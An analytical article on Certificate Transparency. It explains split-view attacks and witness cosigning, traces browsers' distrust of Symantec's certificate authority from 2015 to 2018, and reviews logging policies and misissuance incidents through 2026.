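A log does not prevent misissuance. An attacker who deceives or controls a CA can get an SCT on the same terms as an honest applicant, and the certificate works immediately. Laurie and colleagues calculated that, if the log behaved correctly, the certificate could remain hidden for at most one merge delay. The revised specification doubles that maximum because a log may also serve a tree head that is already one merge delay old. With a merge delay of 24 hours, the certificate could remain hidden for two days. Even after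 the log publishes it, the certificate keeps working until somebody notices it and the CA or a browser maker blocks it.

A log also doesn't check whether a domain's owner requested a certificate. An entry for google.com looks the same whether Google or a thief ordered it, and usually only the owner can tell. Clark and van Oorschot contrast logs with a stricter idea, a public list of every valid certificate. Browsers would reject any certificate not on the list, so removing a certificate would revoke it. Clark and van Oorschot knew of no complete proposal for such a list. Whoever maintained it would have enormous power over the web. A log operator has much less because the log's rules require it to publish good and bad certificates alike.

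RFC 6962 also leaves punishment to "existing business mechanisms", which in practice means asking the CA to revoke the certificate or asking the root programs to distrust the CA. A log makes such requests easier to support because each entry carries the CA's signature. The CA therefore can't plausibly deny having issued the certificate, though it can still claim that doing so was an honest mistake.

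All of this depends on someone monitoring the logs. Laurie warned that a log too large for anyone to monitor would be useless, so he argued for admitting only certificates from recognised CAs. Owners of small websites will not download billions of entries, so they must rely on a monitoring service, and some may not know the logs exist. Logs also help attackers somewhat by publishing the names of internal or forgotten subdomains, some of which reveal what software an organisation uses.

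Laurie believed that users of browsers without SCT checks would enjoy a kind of herd immunity once other browsers began checking. That seems right for attacks on the general public, where some victims are likely to have a browser that rejects the certificate, as happened in Iran. It is less convincing for targeted attacks, because an attacker who knows that the victim's browser ignores SCTs can use an unlogged certificate without triggering an alarm.

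### The split view

The proofs described so far establish that a certificate belongs to a particular tree, or that one tree extends another, but not that everyone is looking at the same tree. A dishonest log can show different trees to different audiences, an attack known as a split view. For example, it can show its victims a tree in which d5 is a rogue certificate for a bank, while showing the bank and every public monitor a tree in which d5 is something harmless. Inclusion and consistency proofs succeed within each tree, so neither audience notices anything wrong.

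Once the log has split, its operator can't merge the two versions undetected, because their trees have different root hashes and no consistency proof can connect a head from one to a later head from the other. To hide the split, the operator has to keep showing each person the same version indefinitely. If two people with different versions ever compare tree heads, they have proof of fraud signed by the log. Heads for the same number of entries will have visibly different root hashes. If the heads are for different numbers of entries, the two people can request a consistency proof, which the log won't be able to produce.

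Laurie and colleagues proposed making such comparisons through "gossip", in which everyone who uses logs would exchange tree heads with everyone else. Laurie suggested attaching the exchange to ordinary web traffic. A browser connecting to a site would send a few tree heads, and the site's server would check or store them and send back a few it had received from others. Because tree heads are signed, nobody can flood the network with invented ones. Participants can also discard an older head once they have proved it consistent with a newer one, so each needs to store only about one per log.

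Gossip is hard to make work in practice. An attacker who controls the victim's connection can intercept the exchange, so the victim's browser must still have the suspicious tree head when it eventually reaches an honest server. Gossip about individual certificates would be more informative, but it would reveal which sites people had visited. Even tree heads can compromise privacy, because a log could sign the same head in many slightly different ways and give each user a different version, which would make the user trackable when they passed it on.

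An ordinary browser receives an SCT with each certificate but no tree head, so it has to request an inclusion proof to learn whether the certificate was added to the log as promised. If it never does, the log's operator could break that promise without the browser detecting it. But requesting the proof directly from the log reveals to its operator which site the user visited. RFC 6962 suggests asking a trusted auditor instead, or requesting proofs for a batch of certificates so that the operator can't tell which of them came from the site the user visited.

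The other proposed remedy is to use witnesses, independent organisations that each remember the last tree head they saw from a log and countersign a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Browsers or auditors would accept a tree head only if enough witnesses had countersigned it. The paper *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* developed this approach. Unlike with gossip, witnesses compare the tree heads before anyone relies on the new one, and the victim does not have to contact anybody else at the time.

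The protection depends on how many witnesses must sign. Suppose there are n witnesses and a tree head needs signatures from k of them. Two conflicting heads need k signatures each, so at least 2k − n witnesses must have signed both. With ten witnesses and a threshold of seven, the overlap is at least

2 × 7 − 10 = 4.

If a log has ten witnesses and requires seven of them to countersign each head, a split view requires at least four dishonest or compromised witnesses, because an honest witness never signs two conflicting heads. The log can keep running with three witnesses offline. With a threshold of nine, an attacker would have to corrupt eight witnesses, but two simultaneous outages would stop the log. With a threshold of five, two separate groups could countersign conflicting heads even if every witness were honest.

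Countersigned tree heads do little for a browser that accepts an SCT alone, because an SCT isn't tied to any tree head. To benefit fully, the browser needs an inclusion proof that leads to a countersigned head. Requiring such a proof would be close to the design Google abandoned when CAs objected to the delay.

In 2014 Laurie wrote that logs introduced no new trusted party, because anyone could check a log and prove that it had cheated. That would be true if gossip or witnessing were in general use. Neither was part of the original specification, which left the details of gossip to a separate document. Without them, the main safeguard against a split view is requiring SCTs from more than one log, which works only if the logs don't collude.

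### The second version

The IETF working group soon began revising the specification. A January 2015 draft by Laurie, Langley and colleagues was meant for the Standards Track, the IETF's route to a formal internet standard. The IETF's record of the later drafts lists December 2015 as the target for submitting the document for approval. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) appeared six years after that target as RFC 9162, with the same "Experimental" status as the original.

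The tree and its proofs work as before, and most of the changes fix technical problems. In the first version, a precertificate was itself a kind of certificate, with the same serial number as the final one, which broke the rule that a CA must never use a serial number twice. The new version gives precertificates a different format. It also allows new logs to use hash functions other than SHA-256, and it lets a website send an inclusion proof along with the SCT. A browser could then check that the certificate was in the log without revealing to the log's operator which site the user was visiting.

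Laurie, Messeri and Stradling are more cautious about the split view than the earlier documents were. They write that a misbehaving log can get around the auditing methods by showing different clients different contents, so each log must be treated as a trusted third party. They describe gossip as an active area of research and leave it undefined. This is a significant retreat from the claim that logs need no trust, and it came from two Google engineers and one from Sectigo, a large CA.

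RFC 9162 formally replaced RFC 6962 but has been little used, and browsers still check SCTs in the 2013 format. The two versions are incompatible, so a log built for RFC 9162 cannot issue SCTs in the older format. A certificate can carry both kinds of SCT, which would have allowed a gradual change. But CAs had no reason to add SCTs that browsers didn't require, and by 2021 the older format already worked across the web.

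## 2015 to 2018: how browsers removed Symantec

Symantec, an American security company, was much harder for browser makers to drop than DigiNotar, a mainly Dutch CA that they could drop within days. Symantec sold certificates under the names VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust, RapidSSL and Equifax, and some of these businesses were among the web's earliest CAs. *Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (Markham, 2017) reproduces a proposal in which Google put Symantec's share at more than 30% of all valid certificates in January 2015, though the share had since fallen. In Mozilla's usage data, Symantec accounted for 42% of the certificate checks in Firefox, but Google warned that busy sites inflated this figure.

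If browsers had rejected all these certificates overnight, almost everyone would have run into warning pages. Suppose that only 20% of secure websites depended on Symantec. A person who visited ten such websites at random would have met at least one warning with probability

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89.

Google feared that so many warnings would teach people to ignore them. Site owners would also have had to choose a new CA quickly, and some had few options because older devices recognise only certain roots, including Symantec's. A browser maker that acted alone would probably have taken the blame, because a site that fails in one browser but works in another makes the first browser look broken.

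### The certificate for google.com

On 14 September 2015, Symantec's Thawte brand issued a precertificate for google.com and www.google.com that Google had not requested. It was for an extended validation (EV) certificate, a type that requires identity checks and that Chrome had required CAs to log since January. Four days later, *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reported that Google had found the precertificate in the logs. In 2011, by contrast, Google had learned of a false certificate from people under attack. The 2015 precertificate came from an internal test at Symantec and was valid for one day. Google blocked the precertificate's key in Chrome and had no reason to think that users had been at risk.

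Symantec reported 23 test certificates that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. The domains belonged to five organisations, including Google and the browser maker Opera. Symantec's count followed an "exhaustive review", according to Wilson (2015) in *Symantec Test Cert Misissuance Incident*. Google's staff then found several more questionable certificates after searching the logs for a few minutes, according to Sleevi (2015) in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, and passed them on to other root programs on 6 October. On 12 October, Symantec announced another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered, which raised the total from 23 to 2,645.

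Most of these certificates were for sites that didn't exist, which an attacker would gain little from impersonating. The industry's rules had allowed test certificates for unregistered domains until April 2014. The other certificates named real sites, and Symantec's staff had access to the private keys for them. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a list of findings with Symantec's replies, traces the practice of issuing such test certificates to 2009. Symantec said that its testers could use old tools to obtain certificates without review, and that the employees who checked applications sometimes skipped steps when the request came from a colleague. It dismissed three people.

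Sleevi, an engineer at Google, was most concerned that Symantec could not work out the extent of the problem even after an alert from Google and an audit of its own. Google therefore required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016, and said Chrome might show users a warning for any that were not logged. At the time, other CAs had to log only their EV certificates. Google also asked Symantec to explain why it had missed the additional certificates, and to have an outside auditor check its claim that its employees had never seen private keys through the testing tool.

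The punishment was mild because Symantec could still sell certificates to anyone. But from June 2016, outsiders could look for its mistakes themselves.

### What the logs revealed in 2017

On 19 January 2017, Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, posted the results of such a search to Mozilla's public mailing list on CAs. Wilson, in *Symantec*, copied his message into Mozilla's bug tracker. Ayer had found four certificates for example.com from July 2016. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, owns that domain and told him it had not authorised them. Two other certificates each covered eleven domains such as test.com and test1.com, most of which had different and apparently unrelated owners. Many certificates gave the organisation's name as "test" and its location as "test", Korea. Several also contained the name of CrossCert, a Korean company.

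Symantec had four partners, CrossCert, Certisign, Certsuperior and Certisur, that checked applicants on its behalf and could issue certificates under its intermediates. *Symantec Response T* (Medin, 2017) gives Symantec's account of what happened at CrossCert. Ayer had listed roughly 270 suspicious certificates from several CAs. Symantec traced 127 of them to its own intermediates and found that CrossCert had issued them all in tests. It withdrew CrossCert's access the same day, and the next day it revoked the 31 certificates that were still valid. Symantec's software had flagged the requests as suspicious, but CrossCert's managers had authorised their staff to override the flags.

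The penalty from 2015 probably helped expose CrossCert. Medin found that all 127 certificates dated from before June 2012 or after June 2016, and the later group fell under the new logging requirement. Without that requirement, ordinary certificates like these might never have reached the logs. They were also easy to spot because their contents were absurd. If CrossCert had issued a certificate with plausible details to the wrong applicant, Ayer would have had no reason to pick it out.

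He also could not have used the logs to judge the partners' other work because, as Mozilla points out, nothing in a certificate identified the partner that had issued it. The remaining facts came from weeks of questions to Symantec and from audit reports.

Symantec told Mozilla that it relied on yearly outside audits to check whether the partners followed the rules. Certsuperior's audit described poorly trained staff and an insecure network, and until 2016 the company had used an unlicensed auditor. Certisur had never had an audit against the Baseline Requirements. CrossCert had left some of the intermediates it could use out of its audit to save money, which Symantec noticed only in 2017. Three of the four partners had also issued EV certificates without the required audits, which Symantec had discovered earlier but had not reported to Mozilla as misissuance. Mozilla considered it luck that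 the other partners had not produced a case like CrossCert's.

Symantec's supervision of other organisations was also weak. It had given UniCredit, an Italian bank, an intermediate certificate of its own, and the bank repeatedly issued certificates that broke the rules. Symantec asked for a proper audit, waited a long time for one and eventually ordered the bank to stop issuing. It revoked the intermediate only after the bank had issued one more certificate. Symantec had also signed a key belonging to the US government's internal certificate system, which apparently caused browsers to trust every certificate in that system, including those from unaudited CAs. IdenTrust, another CA, had done the same but revoked its signature about a week after Mozilla raised the matter, whereas Symantec let its signature expire.

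The root programs already had some of this information. For two years running, auditors of Symantec's GeoTrust brand had noted that reports on outside organisations were missing or inadequate. Mozilla admits that it had not objected to the problems in the 2015 audits when it received them, and it concluded that it could not fairly punish Symantec for those audits alone.

### 127 certificates or 30,000

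In its March 2017 proposal, Google said the number of misissued certificates had grown from an initial 127 to "at least 30,000", issued over several years. Symantec called Google's statements "exaggerated and misleading". In a statement reported by SecurityWeek, it said the number was 127 and that no consumer had been harmed.

Symantec's figure of 127 counted only the certificates it had confirmed as wrong, while Google's 30,000 almost certainly counted all those under review from the four partners. Mozilla records that CrossCert had issued more than 10,000 of these and the other three partners more than 20,000. Nobody could vouch for the partners' checks, but most of the rest may well have gone to the right applicants.

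Google's wording was too strong, because nobody had shown that all 30,000 broke the rules. Symantec's number was too low even on its own evidence. Symantec had found that CrossCert's records of its checks failed to meet the Baseline Requirements, under which a CA must revoke a certificate once it learns that the certificate was not issued according to the rules, even if every detail in it is true.

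Symantec refused to revoke all of the partners' certificates. Instead, it closed the partner programme for website certificates, repeated the checks on every active CrossCert certificate and reviewed the other partners' records. Medin argued that revocation disrupts the organisations that rely on a certificate, so CAs should reserve it for clear security risks. Sleevi replied on the mailing list with a long series of questions. He asked which clause allowed a CA to recheck such certificates when the rules called for revocation within 24 hours, and whether Symantec thought it could ignore requirements it disagreed with.

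Sleevi's interpretation of the rules was better, but Symantec was probably right that revoking 30,000 certificates in a day would have done more immediate damage than leaving them in use. Mozilla called the closure of the partner programme swift and comprehensive. It was less impressed by the review of the other three partners, because Symantec relied on records kept by companies whose audits had shown problems.

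According to TechTarget, Symantec also complained that Google had singled it out. There was some truth in this, since more than half of the certificates on Ayer's list came from other CAs. A week later, Jeremy (2017) sent the CA/Browser Forum *Test Certificates*, which counted 663 certificates labeled "test" from several CAs. These certificates weren't necessarily misissued, since a CA may run tests on a domain it owns, but the count suggests that Symantec wasn't the only CA that tested carelessly.

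A related defence is that a very large CA will make more mistakes than a small one even if it is equally careful. TuneTheWeb's *Thoughts on Google versus Symantec* raised this possibility but noted that other large CAs, such as Comodo, did not have as bad a reputation. Scale could account for some of the minor items on Mozilla's list, such as five certificates that used an outdated hash function after the deadline, an error other CAs also made. But scale is a poor excuse for Symantec letting four other companies issue certificates and then failing to notice what their audits left out.

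### From Google's proposal to the July plan

Google published its proposal on 23 March 2017, on a public mailing list for changes to Chrome. It had not used this procedure for decisions about CAs before. Chrome would gradually lower the maximum lifetime it accepted for Symantec's certificates, from 33 months in Chrome 59 to nine months in Chrome 64, due in January 2018. Site owners whose certificates exceeded the limit would have to replace them. They could get the replacements from Symantec, but Symantec would have to repeat its checks. Chrome would also stop displaying the EV status of Symantec's certificates for at least a year.

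Mozilla was running its own inquiry under Gervase Markham. Markham (2017) classed six of Symantec's failures as major in *Symantec Conclusions and Next Steps* and invited the company to propose a remedy. Symantec replied on 26 April, offering audits of all its active EV certificates and of those its former partners had issued, followed by quarterly audits of its operations. Customers would be able to choose certificates lasting three months. Symantec would check the domain again at nine months for any certificate that lasted longer, but the customer would not have to replace it.

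Most of the reply was about disruption. Symantec said, without giving a source, that it secured more than 80% of the world's online shopping transactions. It said large customers had told it that some of their devices and mobile apps accepted only certificates from Symantec's roots, and that just planning a move to another CA could take months or even years. It added that these companies rarely let employees discuss security in public. The difficulty was real, since Dutch organisations had needed months to replace DigiNotar's certificates. But Symantec had an obvious interest in overstating it, and nobody else could question the customers because Symantec did not name them.

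One participant on Mozilla's list answered that more audits and a promise to improve gave users no reason to trust Symantec's existing certificates. He suggested phasing out the old roots while Symantec started again with new ones. Devices that depended on the old roots could keep using them as a private system outside the browsers' control. By May, Google was working on a similar plan, in which another company would issue certificates for Symantec while Symantec rebuilt its own systems.

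The remaining dispute was about dates. Under its May proposal, Google would have rejected certificates issued before June 2015 from the end of August 2017, and those issued before June 2016 from January 2018. Markham wanted a single date, 1 December 2017, for all certificates issued before June 2016. On 27 July, Google announced its final decision, which set later dates than either proposal.

| | Google's proposal, March 2017 | Symantec's offer, April 2017 | Final plan, July 2017 |
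|---|---|---|---|
| Existing certificates | Owners replace the longer-lasting ones by January 2018 | They stay valid, with more audits and checks | Those from before June 2016 fail in April 2018, the rest in October 2018 |
| New certificates | Symantec issues them for nine months at most | Symantec issues them, with three months as an option | Another company issues them from December 2017 |
| Symantec's old roots | Chrome keeps them | Browsers keep them | Chrome and Firefox stop trusting them |

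The July plan gave Symantec's customers more time than Google had first proposed, but it was much harsher on Symantec. In March, Google was willing to let the company keep issuing certificates from its old roots. By July, it had decided to reject all certificates from those roots.

Google said it chose the April date because Chrome 62, due in October 2017, would have given site owners too little notice. The next few versions, or their test releases, fell around the end of the year, when many companies freeze changes to their systems. Alex Gaynor, a participant on Mozilla's list, replied that a company with a freeze in December could replace its certificates in November. He also thought that CAs should not gain from dragging out the process. Another participant, Eric Mill, accused Symantec of "hardball tactics". He believed the company had answered Mozilla as little and as late as possible,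 brought in Google's executives to get a weaker plan, and alarmed its customers with a misleading message about a deadline in August. Tom's Hardware reported that Symantec had met with Google several times, but Mill's account of Symantec's motives was his own inference.

Mozilla could still have chosen an earlier date for Firefox. Sites with old Symantec certificates would then have stopped working in Firefox months before they stopped working in Chrome, which had around 60% of the browser market, according to iTnews' *Chrome to distrust Symantec certificates from next year*. One participant pointed out that acting early would do little for the web as a whole while Chrome's users remained exposed. On 1 August, Markham announced that Mozilla would match Google's dates to within a few weeks, though it would have preferred earlier ones.

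### How Chrome withdrew its trust

Symantec's old infrastructure stopped issuing certificates for browsers on 1 December 2017. Chrome 65 rejected any certificates the old infrastructure issued after that date, according to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*. Under a special agreement, customers could still get certificates from the old roots for non-browser use on older devices.

Chrome 66, due in April 2018, rejected Symantec certificates issued before June 2016. Google chose this group because Symantec had not been required to log most of them, so the victim of a false certificate might have no way to find out about it. Later certificates came from the same troubled company, but the public could inspect them, so Google was willing to accept them for another six months.

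Chrome 70 rejected the rest in October 2018. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) made an exception for a small number of certificates from intermediates that other organisations ran and audited independently. Symantec had told Mozilla in April 2017 that only Google and Apple still ran such intermediates under its GeoTrust roots, so the exception probably covered certificates that two major browser makers had issued themselves. The exception was defensible because Symantec's failures were weak evidence of how Google or Apple ran their intermediates, but a smaller organisation might have found it harder to obtain.

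A site owner could get a working replacement from any other trusted CA, or from Symantec's successor, DigiCert, without changing supplier. Symantec had chosen DigiCert to issue certificates on its behalf, then decided to abandon its plan to rebuild and sell DigiCert the whole certificate business. The SSL Store's *Official* (2017) put the price at nearly $1 billion plus a 30% share in DigiCert. Rowley (2017) wrote in *How to Maintain Trust in Your Symantec-Issued Certificates* that customers could keep ordering through Symantec's website while DigiCert did the checking and signing, and could replace affected certificates for free. Rowley was a DigiCert executive writing to reassure customers, but his description fits the browsers' main demand, which was that Symantec stop issuing certificates itself.

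Site owners had almost nine months between Google's final decision and the release of Chrome 66, and nearly fifteen months before Chrome 70. Many certificates expired in that time and needed replacing anyway. From October 2017, Chrome's developer tools showed a warning on sites that Chrome 66 would block. Pre-release versions of Chrome also applied each change first, and Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) advised owners to test their sites with them.

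Even so, some sites missed the deadline. Chromium reported that many replaced their certificates only after the test version of Chrome 70 had begun to reject them, but it did not say how many sites were left. Google still expected enough failures that it applied the final change to a small percentage of Chrome 70's users first and extended it to everyone over several weeks. This gave site owners a chance to hear complaints before all their visitors saw the warning. Companies could switch off the change on their own computers until 1 January 2019. Mozilla had left open whether Firefox would follow in October or at the end of November.

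### WoSign, StartCom and the advantages of size

In 2016, browser makers acted against two smaller CAs, WoSign and StartCom, for backdating certificates, which means giving them a false start date so that they appear older than a rule that would forbid them. In April 2017, WoSign's Richard Wang wrote in the Symantec discussion on Mozilla's list that distrust had been disastrous for WoSign and its customers, and that the company was still working on replacements almost six months later. He supported Symantec's offer because Symantec had more customers than WoSign, and larger ones. Sleevi replied that an organisation that knowingly deceives people will find it hard to regain their trust.

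WoSign's dishonesty is a good reason to have treated it more severely than Symantec. Symantec had also backdated a certificate, around the end of 2013, for a customer that still needed an outdated type of key. But it reported the certificate to Mozilla in January 2014, and Mozilla did not treat the false date as a violation in itself. Symantec's other failures look more like neglect than deceit, although it was slow to reveal them.

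The smaller CAs received some of the same consideration. Mozilla had let WoSign propose a remedy before deciding, and Markham cited this as a reason to give Symantec the same chance. StartCom's old roots were still in Mozilla's root store in April 2017, months after Mozilla had distrusted the company. This suggests that Mozilla stopped trusting StartCom's new certificates first and let existing ones keep working for a while. By then, StartCom was preparing to apply for readmission with new roots.

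Symantec's size mainly delayed its removal, and by 2017 could no longer prevent it. Twenty-one months passed between Ayer's message and Chrome 70, and Google said it was weighing the risk to users against the disruption. Symantec's size may also have led Google to be lenient in 2015, when it responded to more than 2,600 unauthorised test certificates with logging and audits. Comparing Symantec with smaller CAs can't settle whether it did, because DigiNotar had concealed a break-in, WoSign had deceived people, and nobody had shown that Symantec's certificates had harmed anyone.

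DigiNotar went bankrupt three weeks after its false Google certificate became public, whereas Symantec received nearly $1 billion and a large stake in the company that took over its customers. The SSL Store, which resold Symantec's certificates, wrote that "an example needed to be made". The sale price made Symantec's removal a less frightening example for the owners of other large CAs, though Symantec might have received more for a business in good standing. The sale did not delay the removal of the old roots, because Markham had already ruled out renegotiating the dates after a change of ownership.

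## 2018 to 2026: what compulsory logging caught and what it missed

Google cut off Symantec's older certificates first because few of them were in the public logs. In the same year, it began requiring every CA to log new certificates. From 24 July 2018, Chrome 68 rejected any publicly trusted certificate issued after 30 April 2018 without proof of logging, according to *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*, a notice to US government agencies. Apple's rule covered certificates issued from 15 October 2018, as DigiCert (2018) told its customers. Firefox did not require logging on desktop until version 135, released in February 2025, according to *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026) adds Android from version 145. Until then, Firefox users had only the herd immunity that Laurie had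 hoped for, in which other people's browsers reject an unlogged certificate and alert others.

### What browsers ask for

Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires two SCTs inside a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and three inside a longer one. At least two of them must come from logs with different operators. Apple has asked for the same numbers since April 2021. Wilson (2021), writing for Apple in *Apple's Next CT Policy Update*, explained that relying on one operator for all of a certificate's SCTs was risky, though Apple did not at first enforce that part of the rule in software. Firefox requires essentially two SCTs. Once the maximum certificate lifetime falls below 180 days, two will be enough everywhere.

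Chrome used to require one SCT from a log run by Google. In *Chrome CT Policy Update*, O'Brien (2022) announced that the two-operator rule would replace this requirement for certificates issued from 15 April 2022.

Chrome rejected unlogged certificates but didn't forbid CAs from issuing them, so they could still be used in software that doesn't check SCTs. DigiCert reports that in June 2026 Google began requiring CAs in Chrome's root program to submit every website certificate to at least one log, whatever its intended use. An honest CA will comply, but an intruder in its systems will not. Even then, the CA can no longer defend an unlogged certificate as one meant for private use, because failing to log it is itself a breach.

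Google publishes a new list of accepted logs every day, and a copy of Chrome that has not received one for 70 days stops checking SCTs. Without this limit, old copies would reject certificates from logs that opened after their last update. But the limit also removes the protection from people whose browsers are most out of date.

### Who runs the logs

Log operators include Google, Cloudflare and the CAs DigiCert, Sectigo, TrustAsia and Let's Encrypt. CAs have the technical skills to run logs and a commercial need for them to work, but their involvement means that some of the organisations under scrutiny also run the logs used to check them. An intruder who controlled both the issuing system and the log of one such CA would need the help of only one other log operator to hide a certificate from the public.

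Let's Encrypt issued more than ten million certificates in a single day for the first time in September 2025. Each certificate needs SCTs from at least two logs, so a day like that adds at least 20 million log entries. Shorter certificate lifetimes will increase that number. A site that replaces its certificate only when it expires needs about two a year if certificates last 200 days, and about eight if they last 47 days.

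Google requires operators to divide their logs by certificate expiry date, to keep each log manageable. According to *Apple CT Log List and Schema Update*, for example, Sectigo's Sabre2025H2 took only certificates that expired in the second half of 2025. Browsers no longer need such a log once every certificate in it has expired.

### How a log fails

Apple requires a log to be available 99% of the time, which permits about three and a half days of outages a year. The log must add each certificate within 24 hours of its SCT and must never show conflicting versions of its tree. Google tests new logs before admitting them, and keeps testing them by submitting its own certificates and timing how long they take to appear. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* lets Google remove a log at any time and for any reason.

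In May 2020, DigiCert announced that someone might have obtained the signing key of one of its logs, Log Server 2. Apple retired the log as of 4 May and ignored any SCT with a later timestamp. But anyone with a log's key can backdate an SCT, so a cut-off date is weak protection against a stolen key. Apple and Google therefore require at least one of the SCTs inside a certificate to come from a log they still accept when the certificate is checked. The others may come from retired logs, so genuine certificates keep working.

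A log can also fail by accident. In 2021, a single flipped bit corrupted one entry's hash in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log, and the published tree no longer matched its contents. DigiCert could not repair the log because correcting the hash would have changed a root it had already signed. A log damaged by accident fails the same mathematical checks that expose a dishonest operator. Retiring a log is still much easier than removing a CA, because existing certificates usually have another valid SCT and CAs can switch to a different log without involving their customers.

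### Checking that logs keep their promises

An SCT is only a log's promise to add a certificate. Ristić (2022) writes in *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy* that Chrome began checking these promises in March 2021 through SCT auditing, which made it safer to drop the requirement for a Google log. Chrome takes a small random sample of the SCTs it receives and asks Google, which keeps copies of the logs, whether the certificates are there. For most users, Chrome first sends only part of a hash, which matches many certificates, so Google doesn't learn which site the user visited. If Google has no matching entry, Chrome reports the full SCT.

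Sampling works much better against mass attacks than against targeted ones. Suppose Chrome checked one connection in 10,000, an invented rate, and an attacker used a certificate that two colluding logs had promised to publish but had hidden. An attack on 298,140 people, the number of addresses in the DigiNotar case, would trigger about 30 checks if each person connected once. The chance of escaping all of them would be

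0.9999^298,140 ≈ 10⁻¹³.

With ten victims, by contrast, the chance of even one check would be about 0.1%.

Witnesses would offer stronger protection against a log that shows different trees to different people. But neither Google's nor Apple's policy requires witnesses to countersign a log's tree head, so countersignatures don't affect what their browsers accept. Google instead tests whether each log shows everyone the same tree. The web therefore relies heavily on Google to catch a split view, although Laurie had wanted a design that added no new trusted party.

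### The move to static logs

Logs built to the 2013 specification have to answer individual queries, for example by looking up hashes and assembling an inclusion proof each time someone requests one. A static log publishes its tree as files, each holding a group of hashes or entries, and readers download the files they need and assemble the proofs themselves. Full files never change, so ordinary web servers and caches can deliver them. This lowers costs for operators and monitors, and may attract operators that aren't large companies.

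According to its *Chrome Root Program Update* (2024), Google was preparing for the new format in October 2024. It has accepted applications from static logs since 1 April 2025. During a trial phase, operators of older logs had to keep them running alongside the new ones. Andrew Ayer, who found CrossCert's test certificates in 2017, announced a revision of the format in March 2026 (Ayer, *static-ct-api v1.1.0*, 2026).

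Google allows a static log at most one minute to add a certificate (the merge delay), whereas Apple allows the older logs 24 hours. In 2013, CAs refused to wait for a log to add their certificates, but static logs have shortened the wait so much that this objection is now much weaker.

### The hijacked country domains of September 2026

In September 2026, attackers took control of the registries that run the country-code domains .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa). They changed the DNS records of selected sites under those domains and used the changes to pass CAs' domain checks. Akamai reports that they obtained at least 12 certificates for Google and YouTube domains, 11 from Let's Encrypt and one from ZeroSSL. The certificates appeared in the logs on 22 September for .gh, 25 September for .sl and 27 September for .as.

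Nobody had broken into the CAs, and Google said it had no reason to think they had done anything wrong. A CA can only check who controls a domain, and for a while the attackers had control. Repeating the check from distant locations would not have helped, because the registry was supplying the false answer, so every location would have received it.

Google blocked the certificates in Chrome through CRLSets and asked the CAs to revoke them, which they had done by 1 October. It then searched the logs and found certificates for other organisations that it believed the same attackers had targeted. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack three country-code domain registries, obtain HTTPS certificates for Google domains* reports that these organisations included several large global brands and popular online services. Google blocked those certificates too and warned the organisations where it could.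 It made the attacks public on 6 October.

The twelve Google certificates were in circulation for four to nine days, depending on the country. DigiNotar's false Google certificate lasted 50 days. The figures are not quite comparable, because DigiNotar was hiding a break-in and the CAs of 2026 were cooperating. Still, the logs clearly made the later investigation easier. At DigiNotar, Fox-IT had to recover serial numbers from a captured server and never found 198 of the certificates. In 2026, anyone who knew which registries had been compromised could list every logged certificate for domains under them and look for odd ones.

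It is less certain that the logs helped with the initial discovery, because Google did not explain how it first learned of the hijacks. Help Net Security says Google learned of them in the week before the announcement, so no earlier than about 28 September. If so, some of the certificates had been in public logs for almost a week before Google noticed, even though Google probably has better tools for watching logs than any other company.

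Other owners may never have noticed. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google advised companies to monitor all their domains, including unused and regional ones, which are easy to forget. Google also warned that its analysis might have missed some victims. An outsider can recognise a suspicious certificate for a famous brand but cannot tell a false certificate for a small Ghanaian business from a routine renewal.

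A CA may reuse a successful domain check for up to 200 days, so an attacker who passed the check during the hijack could have asked for a new certificate even after the old ones were revoked and the owner regained control. Google therefore recommended DNS records that name both the permitted CA and the customer account allowed to order from it. An attacker can change such a record during a hijack, but once the owner restores it, the CA should refuse orders from the attacker's account.

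Chrome's block did not protect people using other browsers, who depended on the CAs' revocations. Logging helped here too, because desktop Firefox's record of revoked certificates covers those in the logs. Mozilla updates this record every 12 hours.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

The Croatian company Fina CA issued its first certificate for Cloudflare's address 1.1.1.1 on 18 February 2024. A member of the public drew attention to the problem on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months later. By then, Fina had issued twelve such certificates, and all were in the public logs.

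They were also easy to recognise as tests. Most of the domain names listed with the address, such as test11.hr, didn't exist, and the certificates gave the customer's name as "TEST D.D.". Ayer had spotted CrossCert's certificates because they contained the same kind of nonsense.

Cloudflare's timeline suggests that Fina's staff saw the mistake repeatedly. They revoked nine of the twelve certificates before the public report, five of them within about half an hour of issue, including one after 59 seconds. On 6 November 2024, they revoked three older ones within five minutes of each other, which looks like a clean-up. But they made the same mistake again in March 2025. On the morning of 18 July 2025, somebody revoked one certificate for 1.1.1.1, issued another, revoked that too, and then issued a third, which stayed valid until September.

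Three certificates were still valid when the case became public. Anyone could have found the oldest in the logs from the start, yet it lasted 102 days, about twice as long as DigiNotar's false Google certificate.

Cloudflare acted quickly once the right team knew about the certificates. Two people had reported them through the company's channel for security problems, on 2 and 3 September, but staff misjudged both reports. A message to a public mailing list at 10:59 on 3 September finally reached the team, which replied 34 minutes later. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning.

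Cloudflare was unusually well placed to catch the problem because it runs logs and offers a service that warns customers about new certificates for their domains. It admits that it "failed three times". First, its software did not raise alerts for certificates that named an IP address. Second, it lacked a good filter to separate suspicious certificates from the huge number it orders legitimately, and staff could not review them all by hand. Third, the alerts were so noisy that it had not switched them on for all its own domains. Unmitigated Risk questioned whether the company had any reliable process for acting on alerts, and the two misjudged reports suggest this was a fair question.

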